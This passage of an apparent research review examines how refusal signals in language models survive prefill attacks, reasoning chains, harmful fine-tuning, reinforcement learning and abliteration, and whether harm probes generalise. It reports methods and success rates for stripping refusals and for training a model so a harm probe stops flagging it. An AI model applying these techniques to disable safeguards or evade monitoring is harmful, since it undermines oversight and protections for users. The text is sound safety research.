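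A broader intervention worked better. Kwon averaged the early hidden states of answers with and without the prefill, took the difference, and added it to new runs. Refusals rose to 74%, compared with none when a random direction was added, while refusals of benign prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. This shows that the early hidden states control whether the model refuses. But the added difference came from runs in which the model was refusing, so it supplies a refusal signal from outside and is not evidence that the complying model already had one.

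To find out how the prefill suppresses refusals, Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to it. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in 1% refusals and 50% harmful content. Blocking attention to the prefill therefore restored some refusals without adding a refusal signal, as a latent safety prior predicts.

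Blocking attention to the prefill also cut harmful content in Qwen2.5-1.5B's base version, from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The base version has had no safety training, so it has no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through language models' general tendency to continue the text before them. When the prefill's influence weakens, the chat model falls back on refusing and the base model writes something less harmful or less useful.

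A small part of the effect seems to depend on chat training. Blocking attention to the prefill makes the compliant continuation less likely. In the chat model, the probability of words that open a refusal rose by an amount equal to 24% of that loss, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon notes that this could be a suppressed refusal returning or a fallback that the model uses when the first continuation fails, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two.

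The dissociation between harm and refusal also appears in larger models, though the prefill has less effect:

| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 100% | 15% |

The prompts that Phi-3-medium complied with still had an average harm score of 0.96. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the attention test reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, much as it did in the smaller base model. In the 7B chat model, the test, which weakens the prefill's influence, eliminated the harmful content that Kwon's scorer could detect. But it did not bring back refusals, which were at 20%, compared with 24% without the intervention.

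## Where does the refusal signal go in models that reason before answering?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it to do this by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, or by *distillation*, which means training it on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. An ordinary chat model starts to refuse or comply in its first words, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens about the request, then a few fixed template tokens that close the reasoning, before it starts its answer. A refusal signal could appear, persist or fade at any point in this sequence.

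Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that some reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through the chain of thought, then lose it at the closing template tokens.

### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues trained a logistic probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token of the closing template, just before the answer. They used 256 examples. Half were refusals of requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful prompts, and half were ordinary answers to harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. A response counted as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The probe correctly classified more than 95% of held-out examples.

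The researchers computed the probe's output, σ(w·h + b), which they called the *refusal score*, at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They rescaled the token positions to run from 0 to 100 to compare chains of different lengths.

In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score for harmful prompts rose gradually to a plateau, then dropped abruptly at the closing template. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. It appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their scores plateaued about as high as those of better-aligned models in the same family. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which did better on the safety tests, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

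The sharp drop in the refusal signal was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the chain of thought short by inserting the closing template early, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models are not inherently unsafe. They argue that these models recognise the harm and form an intention to refuse, but that this intention is suppressed just before the answer. This is close to the idea of a latent safety prior.

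### Refusal suppression heads

As with the template tokens after a prompt, differences at the closing template must come from earlier text through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that lower the refusal score there. They took the vector that a single head adds to the residual stream at the cliff and applied the probe to that vector alone:

s(head) = w·(vector added by the head) + b

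They left out σ, so contributions from different heads add up. For example, if the rest of the model brings w·h + b to 1.5, the refusal score is 0.82. A head that contributes −1.5 lowers the sum to 0 and the score to 0.50. This method measures only a head's direct effect on the score, not its effect through later layers.

A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The researchers call them *refusal suppression heads*. To test them, they set the heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the result to keep the text from breaking down. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because removing many heads can make the output collapse. Removing 3%, or about 31 of the 1,024 heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, brought the attack success rate below 10%. With all heads intact, the two distilled models had rates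 between 19% and 38%, depending on the model and test set.

### Choosing training data by the size of the cliff

If a model already has a refusal signal and loses it only at the end, a little training on the worst cases might be enough to repair it. Yin and colleagues scored each example in a safety training set of about 40,000 by the height of its cliff:

misalignment = plateau score − final score

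They then fine-tuned the models on the 700 examples with the largest values, and compared the results with fine-tuning on larger sets chosen by keyword matching or by a separate safety model, LlamaGuard. The table gives attack success rates on plain harmful requests (JailbreakBench) and adversarial ones (WildJailbreak). "Llama" and "Qwen" are the two distilled models.

| Training data | Examples | Llama, plain | Qwen, plain | Llama, adversarial | Qwen, adversarial |
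|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by LlamaGuard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in the abstract and 1.3% in the introduction. The table supports the 1.7% figure, since 700 of 40,000 is 1.75%. The introduction also reports a resulting attack success below 5%, but the values in the table range from 3% to 6%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a point or less, compared with 2 to 2.5 points after training on the whole set.

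These results don't show that the cliff is a good way to choose examples, because the researchers did not train on 700 random examples, which might have worked nearly as well. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, obtained refusal rates above 95% with as few as 50 safety examples.

### What does the plateau measure?

The probe's training set contained no harmful requests that the model answered, so harm and refusal are confounded. A high score could reflect either one, or the kind of reasoning that harmful requests produce.

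The cliff helps show what the probe detects at the final template token. If the probe detected only a harmful topic, harmful requests would score high there whatever the model did next. They score low in the models that tend to comply, so the probe must be sensitive to something closer to the outcome at that token. But the score is read from the last layer just before the answer, so a low score may mean little more than that the answer won't begin with a stock apology.

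The plateau is harder to interpret, because the researchers trained the probe at one token and applied it to hundreds of others. In the middle of the reasoning, the next word is rarely the start of a refusal to the user, so a high score there can't mean the same thing as at the end. It might reflect harm, or reasoning text that discusses why the request is dangerous. The drop from plateau to cliff could therefore reflect a change in what the probe detects rather than a loss of the refusal signal. Yin and colleagues point out that benign prompts show no cliff at the same template tokens, so those tokens don't lower every score. But the probe was trained to give harmless prompts low scores, so those scores had little room to fall.

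The training settings in the paper's appendix give another reason to doubt the probe's scores at tokens it wasn't trained on. All the training examples fit in one batch, so five passes through the data amount to five updates. At the listed learning rate, each update can move a weight by roughly 0.001, so all five can move it by roughly 0.005. By default, the software starts the weights of a probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at random values between −0.016 and 0.016. If the researchers used exactly these settings, much of the probe's direction comes from its random starting values. The probe could still be accurate at the token it was trained on, but this randomness could shift its scores at other tokens arbitrarily.

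The refusal labels are also narrow, because every refusal used to train Yin and colleagues' probe contains a stock phrase. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) checked 50 responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B by hand and found that such phrases identified only 36% of its refusals. Some responses with low final scores might therefore be refusals that open differently, for instance by calling the question sensitive.

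### What the head ablation adds

Removing the 3% of heads picked out using the probe changed the models' answers as well as the probe's readings. LlamaGuard 4, a separate model, classified far fewer of the answers as harmful. This suggests that the probe's direction is related to compliance, unless removing any 3% of heads would have the same effect.

The paper reports no test with randomly chosen heads, which would rule this out. Epifantsev and colleagues included one in their multiple-choice experiment. Yin and colleagues also measured attack success and treated everything else as refusal, so a vague or garbled answer would count as a refusal. They don't report how often the models refused harmless requests after the ablation.

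Despite those reservations, this is still one of the better pieces of evidence for a recoverable refusal. The intervention adds no refusal direction, and if the heads suppress refusal, removing them should bring refusals back. But the heads may instead carry details from the request or the reasoning that the model needs to comply. Removing them would then make harmful answers less likely even in a model with no suppressed refusal.

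The ablation also doesn't support the plateau. The researchers chose the heads by their effect at the closing template, where the probe is more reliable, so the result would be the same whatever the scores in the middle of the reasoning represent.

### Other measurements along the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, used a different measure and found the drop at the start of the reasoning. They studied the same two distilled models and a 14-billion-parameter one. They computed refusal vectors from ordinary chat models of the same families by disabling heads that support refusal and recording how the hidden states changed. Adding these vectors to the reasoning models lowered attack success from 45% to 21% in the Llama model and from 59% to 27% in the smaller Qwen model, so the vectors affect refusal in these models.

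While the reasoning models read a harmful prompt, their projection onto these vectors partly matched that of the chat models. At the first token of the reasoning it fell sharply, while in the chat models it stayed high. Relative to the average size of the projections, the gap between the two kinds of model grew by 189% for the Llama model and 100% for the larger Qwen model, but only 20% for the smaller Qwen model. Yin and colleagues report no such drop, but a drop lasting only a token or two would be hard to see on their curve, which compresses a whole chain of thought into 100 steps.

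Some of this early drop probably reflects the opening word rather than a loss of refusal. The distilled models nearly always open their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, and in the Llama model the projection also fell on harmless prompts. But the opening word does affect whether the models comply. Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen model.

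In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. To avoid confusing harm with refusal, they labelled each example by whether the model's final answer was a refusal, and analysed harmful and benign prompts separately. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier that used only the identity of that token did little better than chance.

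They also measured how far apart the eventual refusals and compliances lay at each point in the reasoning:

J = |mean(refused) − mean(complied)|² / spread within the two groups

J was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. If harmful prompts all have a high refusal score during the reasoning and separate only at the closing template, as in the refusal cliff, the two groups should be close together in the middle and far apart at the end. The cliff does not predict the separation at the start, before the model has written any reasoning.

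Ri and colleagues then tested how early the outcome becomes fixed. They kept the first part of a chain of thought, sampled eight final answers from it, and computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. Only 15–34% of the chains switched between sentences that leaned towards refusing and ones that leaned towards complying, and 71–92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final answer. The results show that visible deliberation about harm is a poor guide to whether a refusal is still undecided. They don't refute the cliff that Yin and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different models.

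### The reasoning text can decide the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues used sampling to investigate where refusals form. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Another model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, answers from the same chain should vary as much as answers from different chains.

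| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers | Average standard deviation, same chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one, at random, scores 1. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Computed separately for each chain, it is 0.4 for the one containing the 1 and 0 for the other four, so the average is 0.08. The halving in the distilled models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

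Results on individual prompts are more convincing. For one request about identity theft, the chain of thought clearly determined the outcome. All the answers sampled from three of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains scored 0, and all those from the other two scored 1.

The researchers selected prompts like this one and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive sentences. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, often after the first. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For the identity theft request, an opening that described someone else asking the question gave an average score of 0.00 over 15 runs, while a close paraphrase gave 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models were distilled from the same model. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose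 training included reinforcement learning on safety, the outcome formed more gradually.

*Beyond a Single Direction* separates the contribution of the text from that of the hidden states. Yang, Meier and colleagues used 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and steered the hidden states away from refusal under different conditions:

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
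|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Many refusals survived the steering when the original reasoning stayed in place, and the rewritten reasoning reversed almost half of them without any steering during the answer. A refusal can therefore persist in the text the model has already written, which the model attends to as it generates later tokens, even when an intervention weakens the refusal signal in its hidden states.

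### Ablating refusal directions in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues had done for chat models. They computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the reasoning tokens. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that refusal depends on different components at different stages. This is another reason to be cautious about applying one probe to every token.

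They ablated each direction in turn and tested 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. The average compliance score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and direction. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ablating the direction from the reasoning gave 0.89, while ablating the one from the prompt gave only 0.29. On a broader set of 487 prompts, ablation cut refusals to between 0.4% and 10.1%, so the directions still have a large effect. Ablation also lowered the models' scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, typically by 5–30%. Arditi and colleagues had found little loss in most chat models, so the directions here are less cleanly separated from the rest of what the model does.

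### Do the two accounts agree?

Yin and colleagues locate the failure at the end of the reasoning, while Yamaguchi and colleagues often find the outcome settled in its first sentence. Both studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a difference between models can't explain why their findings differ. They agree that the reasoning affects whether the model refuses, which is consistent with the models refusing more often when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short.

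Their results are compatible if the plateau reflects recognition of harm. The refusal score could then stay high whether the reasoning is heading toward refusal or compliance, while the reasoning text determines the outcome. At the closing template, attention heads would carry that outcome into the hidden state that produces the answer's first word. The cliff would be where the probe can first detect compliance, not where the model abandons a refusal. Recognition of harm may also weaken during the reasoning. Yong and Bach found that models trained to reason on harmless problems come to represent harmful requests as less harmful, and that reversing this change during the reasoning restores refusals.

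The results conflict if the plateau is an intention to refuse that lasts until the final tokens, because it is then hard to see how the wording of the first sentence could already have fixed the outcome. However, the finding about the first sentence comes from prompts selected because the reasoning decides their outcome, and late suppression might still explain what happens on other prompts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' paired chains of thought allow a direct test, which neither study runs. The test would compare refusal scores for a single harmful prompt along chains that end in refusal and chains that end in compliance. If the plateau is equally high in both, it reflects the request. If it is lower in the chains that end in compliance, the model loses the signal well before the cliff.

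## Does the signal survive training that removes refusals?

A disguised prompt or a prefill leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model still refuses the next time someone asks plainly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the weights, and afterwards the model may answer plainly worded requests too. This makes fine-tuning a harder test of whether a refusal signal persists. It could erase the signal from the hidden states, or leave it there but change the later layers that used to turn it into a refusal. Zhao et al. and Zhang et al. both found that signs of harm largely outlast such training, but their results don't establish whether the refusal signal does.

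### Fixed and retrained probes

Researchers either apply a probe trained on the original model unchanged to the fine-tuned one (a *fixed* probe) or train a new probe from scratch on the fine-tuned model's hidden states (a *retrained* probe). If a retrained probe works, the information is still present in some form. Success with a fixed probe also shows that the information still lies along the same direction as in the original model.

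In an invented example, each hidden state has two entries. The probe trained on the original model uses only the first and flags any prompt for which that entry exceeds 2.

| Model | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | Ranks the harmful prompt higher and flags it | Separates them |
| Fine-tuned, states shifted | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | Ranks the harmful prompt higher but flags neither | Separates them |
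| Fine-tuned, difference rotated | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | Gives both the same score | Separates them |

AUC depends only on whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones. After the shift, the fixed probe's AUC is still 1 even though it flags nothing. After the rotation, its AUC is 0.5. A retrained probe has an AUC of 1 in all three rows, so it can succeed even if the model's original route from harm to refusal no longer works.

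Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models that can write code, each on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained separate probes on the original and fine-tuned versions at every layer, using 300 harmful and 300 benign cybersecurity requests. In the late layers of all three fine-tuned models, the probes' AUC on held-out requests stayed above 0.97, close to its value before fine-tuning. Yet these models gave harmful answers to 97–98% of the harmful requests in a separate test.

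The researchers caution that they trained the probes independently on each version. The result therefore shows that harm is still decodable, but not that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

Their other measurements suggest it did change. They recomputed the harmfulness direction in five fine-tuned models, including these three, and found it 54° from the original on average and 72° away in Llama-3.2-3B. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts keeps its length, its component along the original direction shrinks to about 59% of its original size at 54° (the cosine of the angle) and 31% at 72°. They used only 48 prompts of each kind, so noise may account for some of the angle. The probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

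Tian and colleagues also followed individual neurons whose activity had distinguished harmful requests in the original models. Between 44% and 55% of them were less active after fine-tuning. The researchers interpret this as suppression, but about half would be less active if fine-tuning had raised or lowered each neuron's activity at random.

The training examples also affect whether the signal survives. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on cybersecurity examples instead of general ones, the model often remained likely to open with a refusal. The probability was above 0.9 for 32 of 110 harmful requests. In 22 of those 32 cases, the model opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content.

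### What happens to the original probe

Probes trained on a base model work about as well after ordinary further training of the model. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, without retraining them, to the models' instruction-tuned and distilled successors, and the AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the distilled models, the safe-to-unsafe direction had rotated. If this rotation were the only cause of loss, the original probes would have kept 82–86% of the separation that retrained probes could achieve, but they kept 88–98%. Some of the rotation was probably in dimensions that the probes don't use, so a large rotation alone doesn't show that the original signal is gone.

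Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested training that, unlike the training above, was aimed at removing refusals. They fine-tuned six models from four families on 100 harmful examples each, after which the models refused almost nothing. They repeated the fine-tuning three times per model and applied fixed probes at four depths. The 72 resulting AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, and 67 of them beat a classifier based on word counts, which scored about 0.84.

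These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each probe on the same prompts it was trained on, though with hidden states from the fine-tuned model. When they used new prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with 0.81 for word counts. The fixed probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but in some layers it does little better than word counts.

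With its original cut-off, the probe's accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lower where fine-tuning had moved the scores further. In another comparison, where two thirds of the prompts were harmful, the probe was right only about a third of the time in several models, as it would be if it labelled every prompt harmless. This resembles the shift in the invented example. Setting a new cut-off using only harmless prompts raised average accuracy on Llama's new prompts from 60% to 71%.

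A model whose refusals depend on a similar cut-off could stop refusing after such a shift, even though it still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this is why the models comply. Fine-tuning may also have moved the models' own cut-offs.

In one fine-tuning experiment, the refusal signal weakened as the model became easier to attack. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) identified a small set of refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples. As training continued, attack success rose, harmful prompts projected less strongly onto the original directions, and directions re-estimated from the fine-tuned model moved away from the original ones.

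The researchers conclude that fine-tuning damages refusal specifically and does not just cause general forgetting. But these measurements cover only refusal directions. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing them with directions unrelated to safety, as Tsatsos did.

A fixed probe can fail quickly when a model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a version of Llama 3 8B against a fixed harm probe. The hidden states shifted across the probe's cut-off within the first five training steps. Retrained probes could still decode harm from the hidden states, so the original probe's failure is not evidence that the information was gone.

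### Patching in the original model's hidden states

Lee and colleagues also tried to restore refusals by patching. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same tokens and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's entire hidden state with the original's. They did this throughout the prompt and the answer. They also tried hidden states that the original model had computed for a different request. The refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, were:

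| Original model's hidden states taken from | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful request | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful request | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 90–95% |
| A harmless request | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0% |

Without patching, the fine-tuned model refused none of these requests. The refusals in the top row may come from the patch itself, since the replacement states are taken from a model that is refusing, so they don't show that the fine-tuned model kept its refusals in a suppressed form. At the last layer, the patch is almost certainly the source, because the hidden state there determines the next token. The fine-tuned model would write roughly what the original would have written, even if it had retained no refusal signal.

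The second row is direct evidence of importing, because at layer 27, hidden states from a different harmful request restored almost as many refusals as those from the request itself. The third row shows that disruption alone doesn't cause the refusals, since states from a harmless request were equally foreign but had little effect.

Patching at layer 18 is more informative about what remains in the fine-tuned model, because the later layers still have to turn the imported state into a refusal. They do so even though fine-tuning has changed their weights, so they can still produce a refusal if they receive the right input. The experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's own hidden states contain such an input.

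Smaller interventions gave mixed results. Adding the original refusal direction back to Llama's hidden states restored refusals to 37% at best, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting restored them to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original had refused. In OLMo-2-13B, a single direction computed from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states worked as well as the full patch at layer 22, but the equivalent direction restored no refusals in Llama at the same layer.

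Undoing part of the weight change is a better test of suppression, because it adds nothing from a refusing run. Lee and colleagues split the change to each weight matrix into independent parts, ranked them by size, and removed the two largest. In four models, the refusal rate returned to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random parts never raised the rate above 26%, although these were not matched in size to the two largest. The models refused again even with the rest of the change in place, as you would expect if the original mechanism were still there but suppressed.

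However, the result depends on how the model was trained. With a broader kind of fine-tuning, Llama's refusal rate after this repair fell from 85% when the model had been trained for one pass through the harmful examples to 34% after eight passes. When training was designed to spread the weight change more evenly, the repair recovered no refusals.

### Freezing the early and middle layers

Patching the original model's hidden state into the fine-tuned model at a certain layer can restore refusals, so freezing every layer up to that point during fine-tuning might preserve them. Lee and colleagues tested this in six models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, none refused more than 3% of harmful requests. In Llama, a patch at layer 15 had restored most refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, but with layers 0 to 17 frozen, restoring most of them took a patch at layer 27 or 28.

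Frozen layers compute exactly what they did in the original model, so when Llama reads a harmful request, any harm or refusal signal up to layer 17 has its original strength. A fixed probe at layer 14 would give the same score as before. The model still complies, so a signal can survive fully in the middle layers without being enough to make a model refuse.

Freezing did change what the models wrote. Across the six models, 30% of answers contained no standard refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard, up from 7% without freezing. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. One repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical. The frozen layers still seem to have some influence that counting refusal phrases doesn't capture, although in Llama the share of such answers rose only from 4% to 9%.

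Freezing worked better when the model was trained on fewer harmful examples. After training on five, Llama still refused 91–96% of harmful requests with freezing, compared with 0–5% without it. The protection had collapsed by 25 examples.

### Different training methods leave different traces

All of these experiments removed refusals with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate harmful answers. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning and *abliteration* in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the reinforcement learning, a judge model rewards the model for harmful answers it generates itself. Abliteration edits the weights so that they no longer add anything to the hidden states along the refusal direction. All three methods raised harmfulness to nearly 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

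The researchers then asked each model to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated whether a request violated safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, both models gave ratings close to the original model's, even though they would comply with the same requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings collapsed. Abliteration had an intermediate effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

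The collapse doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning erased the models' representation of harm, because the training also damaged other abilities, particularly in Llama. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and Qwen's score on a test of following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. The models may have become worse at answering rating questions in general. Tian and colleagues could still decode harm from a different fine-tuned version of the same Llama model, so a model may hold this information without being able to report it.

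Kabir and Tiganj next added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. Average harmfulness changed as follows:

| Training method | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Among the supervised models, only Qwen was unresponsive to reflection, although the researchers describe them all that way. With reflection, Llama's harmfulness fell by about as much after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning, though the supervised model was so badly damaged that its lower score may reflect confused answers. Qwen after reinforcement learning is the clearest case of recovery by prompt, but the instruction raises the possibility of refusing, so part of the apparent recovery comes from the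 instruction itself.

For the last test, Kabir and Tiganj used a fixed refusal direction v from the original model. They changed only the component of the hidden state along v:

h' = h + λ(v·h(original) − v·h)v

Setting λ = 1 returns the component to its value in the original model. This brought refusals back strongly after abliteration, partly after reinforcement learning, and hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning. Before this repair, the models trained by reinforcement learning had also kept much more of the original difference along v between harmful and benign prompts than the supervised models.

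The patch's success after abliteration is unsurprising, because the patch puts back the component that the edit removed, but it shows that the later layers still respond to that component. After reinforcement learning, much of the component was already present while the model complied, so the patch's partial success suggests that the component has lost some of its influence over the answer.

Reinforcement learning may also have taught Llama to comply more broadly. When Kabir and Tiganj asked it about things that don't exist, it made up information 97% of the time, up from 16% before the training. A little more training to admit its limits reduced this to 2%, but the model still complied with 76% of harmful requests, down from 81%.

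| Training method | Measured with the original model's probe or direction | Measured with a retrained probe | What brought refusals back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ranking by harm mostly kept, cut-off mostly lost, refusal component weaker | Harm decodable, with late-layer AUC above 0.97 | The original model's full hidden states, or undoing the largest weight changes in some cases |
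| Reinforcement learning | Much of the refusal component kept | Not measured | A reflection prompt, especially in Qwen, and partly the original refusal component |
| Abliteration | Refusal component almost gone | Not measured | The original refusal component |

After supervised fine-tuning, there is much stronger evidence that harmfulness can be decoded from the hidden states than that a refusal signal is still active. Abliteration removes the refusal component, but the model can still be able to judge harm, and to refuse if the component is restored. Reinforcement learning comes closest to leaving a suppressed refusal in place. That result rests on one study of two models, which did not repeat the training or match the learning rates and number of updates between methods. Some of the difference from supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from how much each method changed the weights.

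## Do the probes detect harm or the wording of harmful prompts?

Fine-tuning and prefills can stop a model from refusing a request without changing the request's wording. A probe that had learned only the typical wording of harmful prompts could therefore keep flagging them, and researchers might mistake that for a lasting harm signal. Lee and colleagues showed that this risk is real, since word counts alone separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as some of their probes did. Wang and colleagues argue that probes for malicious inputs generally work this way, relying on alarming words and familiar phrasing.

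### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the last layer's hidden state at each prompt's last token and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

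They then trained each probe on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on two other harmful sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a harmless one, Dolly. The table shows the share of each test set that each probe flagged as harmful, for 5 of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
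|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

The best probe flagged 43.4% of an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, and the worst flagged none. In 9 of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A misplaced cut-off alone can't explain this, because if the harmful prompts still ranked above the harmless ones, any cut-off would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts.

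The form of the prompts may explain part of the failure. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Write a poem about spring". A probe can separate these training sets by using question form as a sign of harm. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless, like Alpaca. Wang and colleagues did not test this cue.

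In their first follow-up study, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same datasets. These classifiers use only how often each word or short phrase occurs in each group, yet their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The original test was therefore easy to do well on using wording alone. The probes may still have relied on something else, but their high accuracy on such data is not evidence that they detect anything beyond vocabulary.

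### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

The second study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data, but only 8% to 37% accurate on the rewritten prompts.

This drop means that the probes still flagged most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. In discussing their next experiment, the researchers count a rewrite as correct when the probe labels it harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe flagged 92% of the rewrites. Across all the models and datasets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. If the researchers had kept the old label, "harmful", an accuracy of 8% would instead mean that the probe had recognized 92% of the rewrites as harmless. One caption states that the probes "maintain high accuracy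 on cleaned malicious content", which does not match the low accuracies reported.

For the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing too. These are the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
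| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

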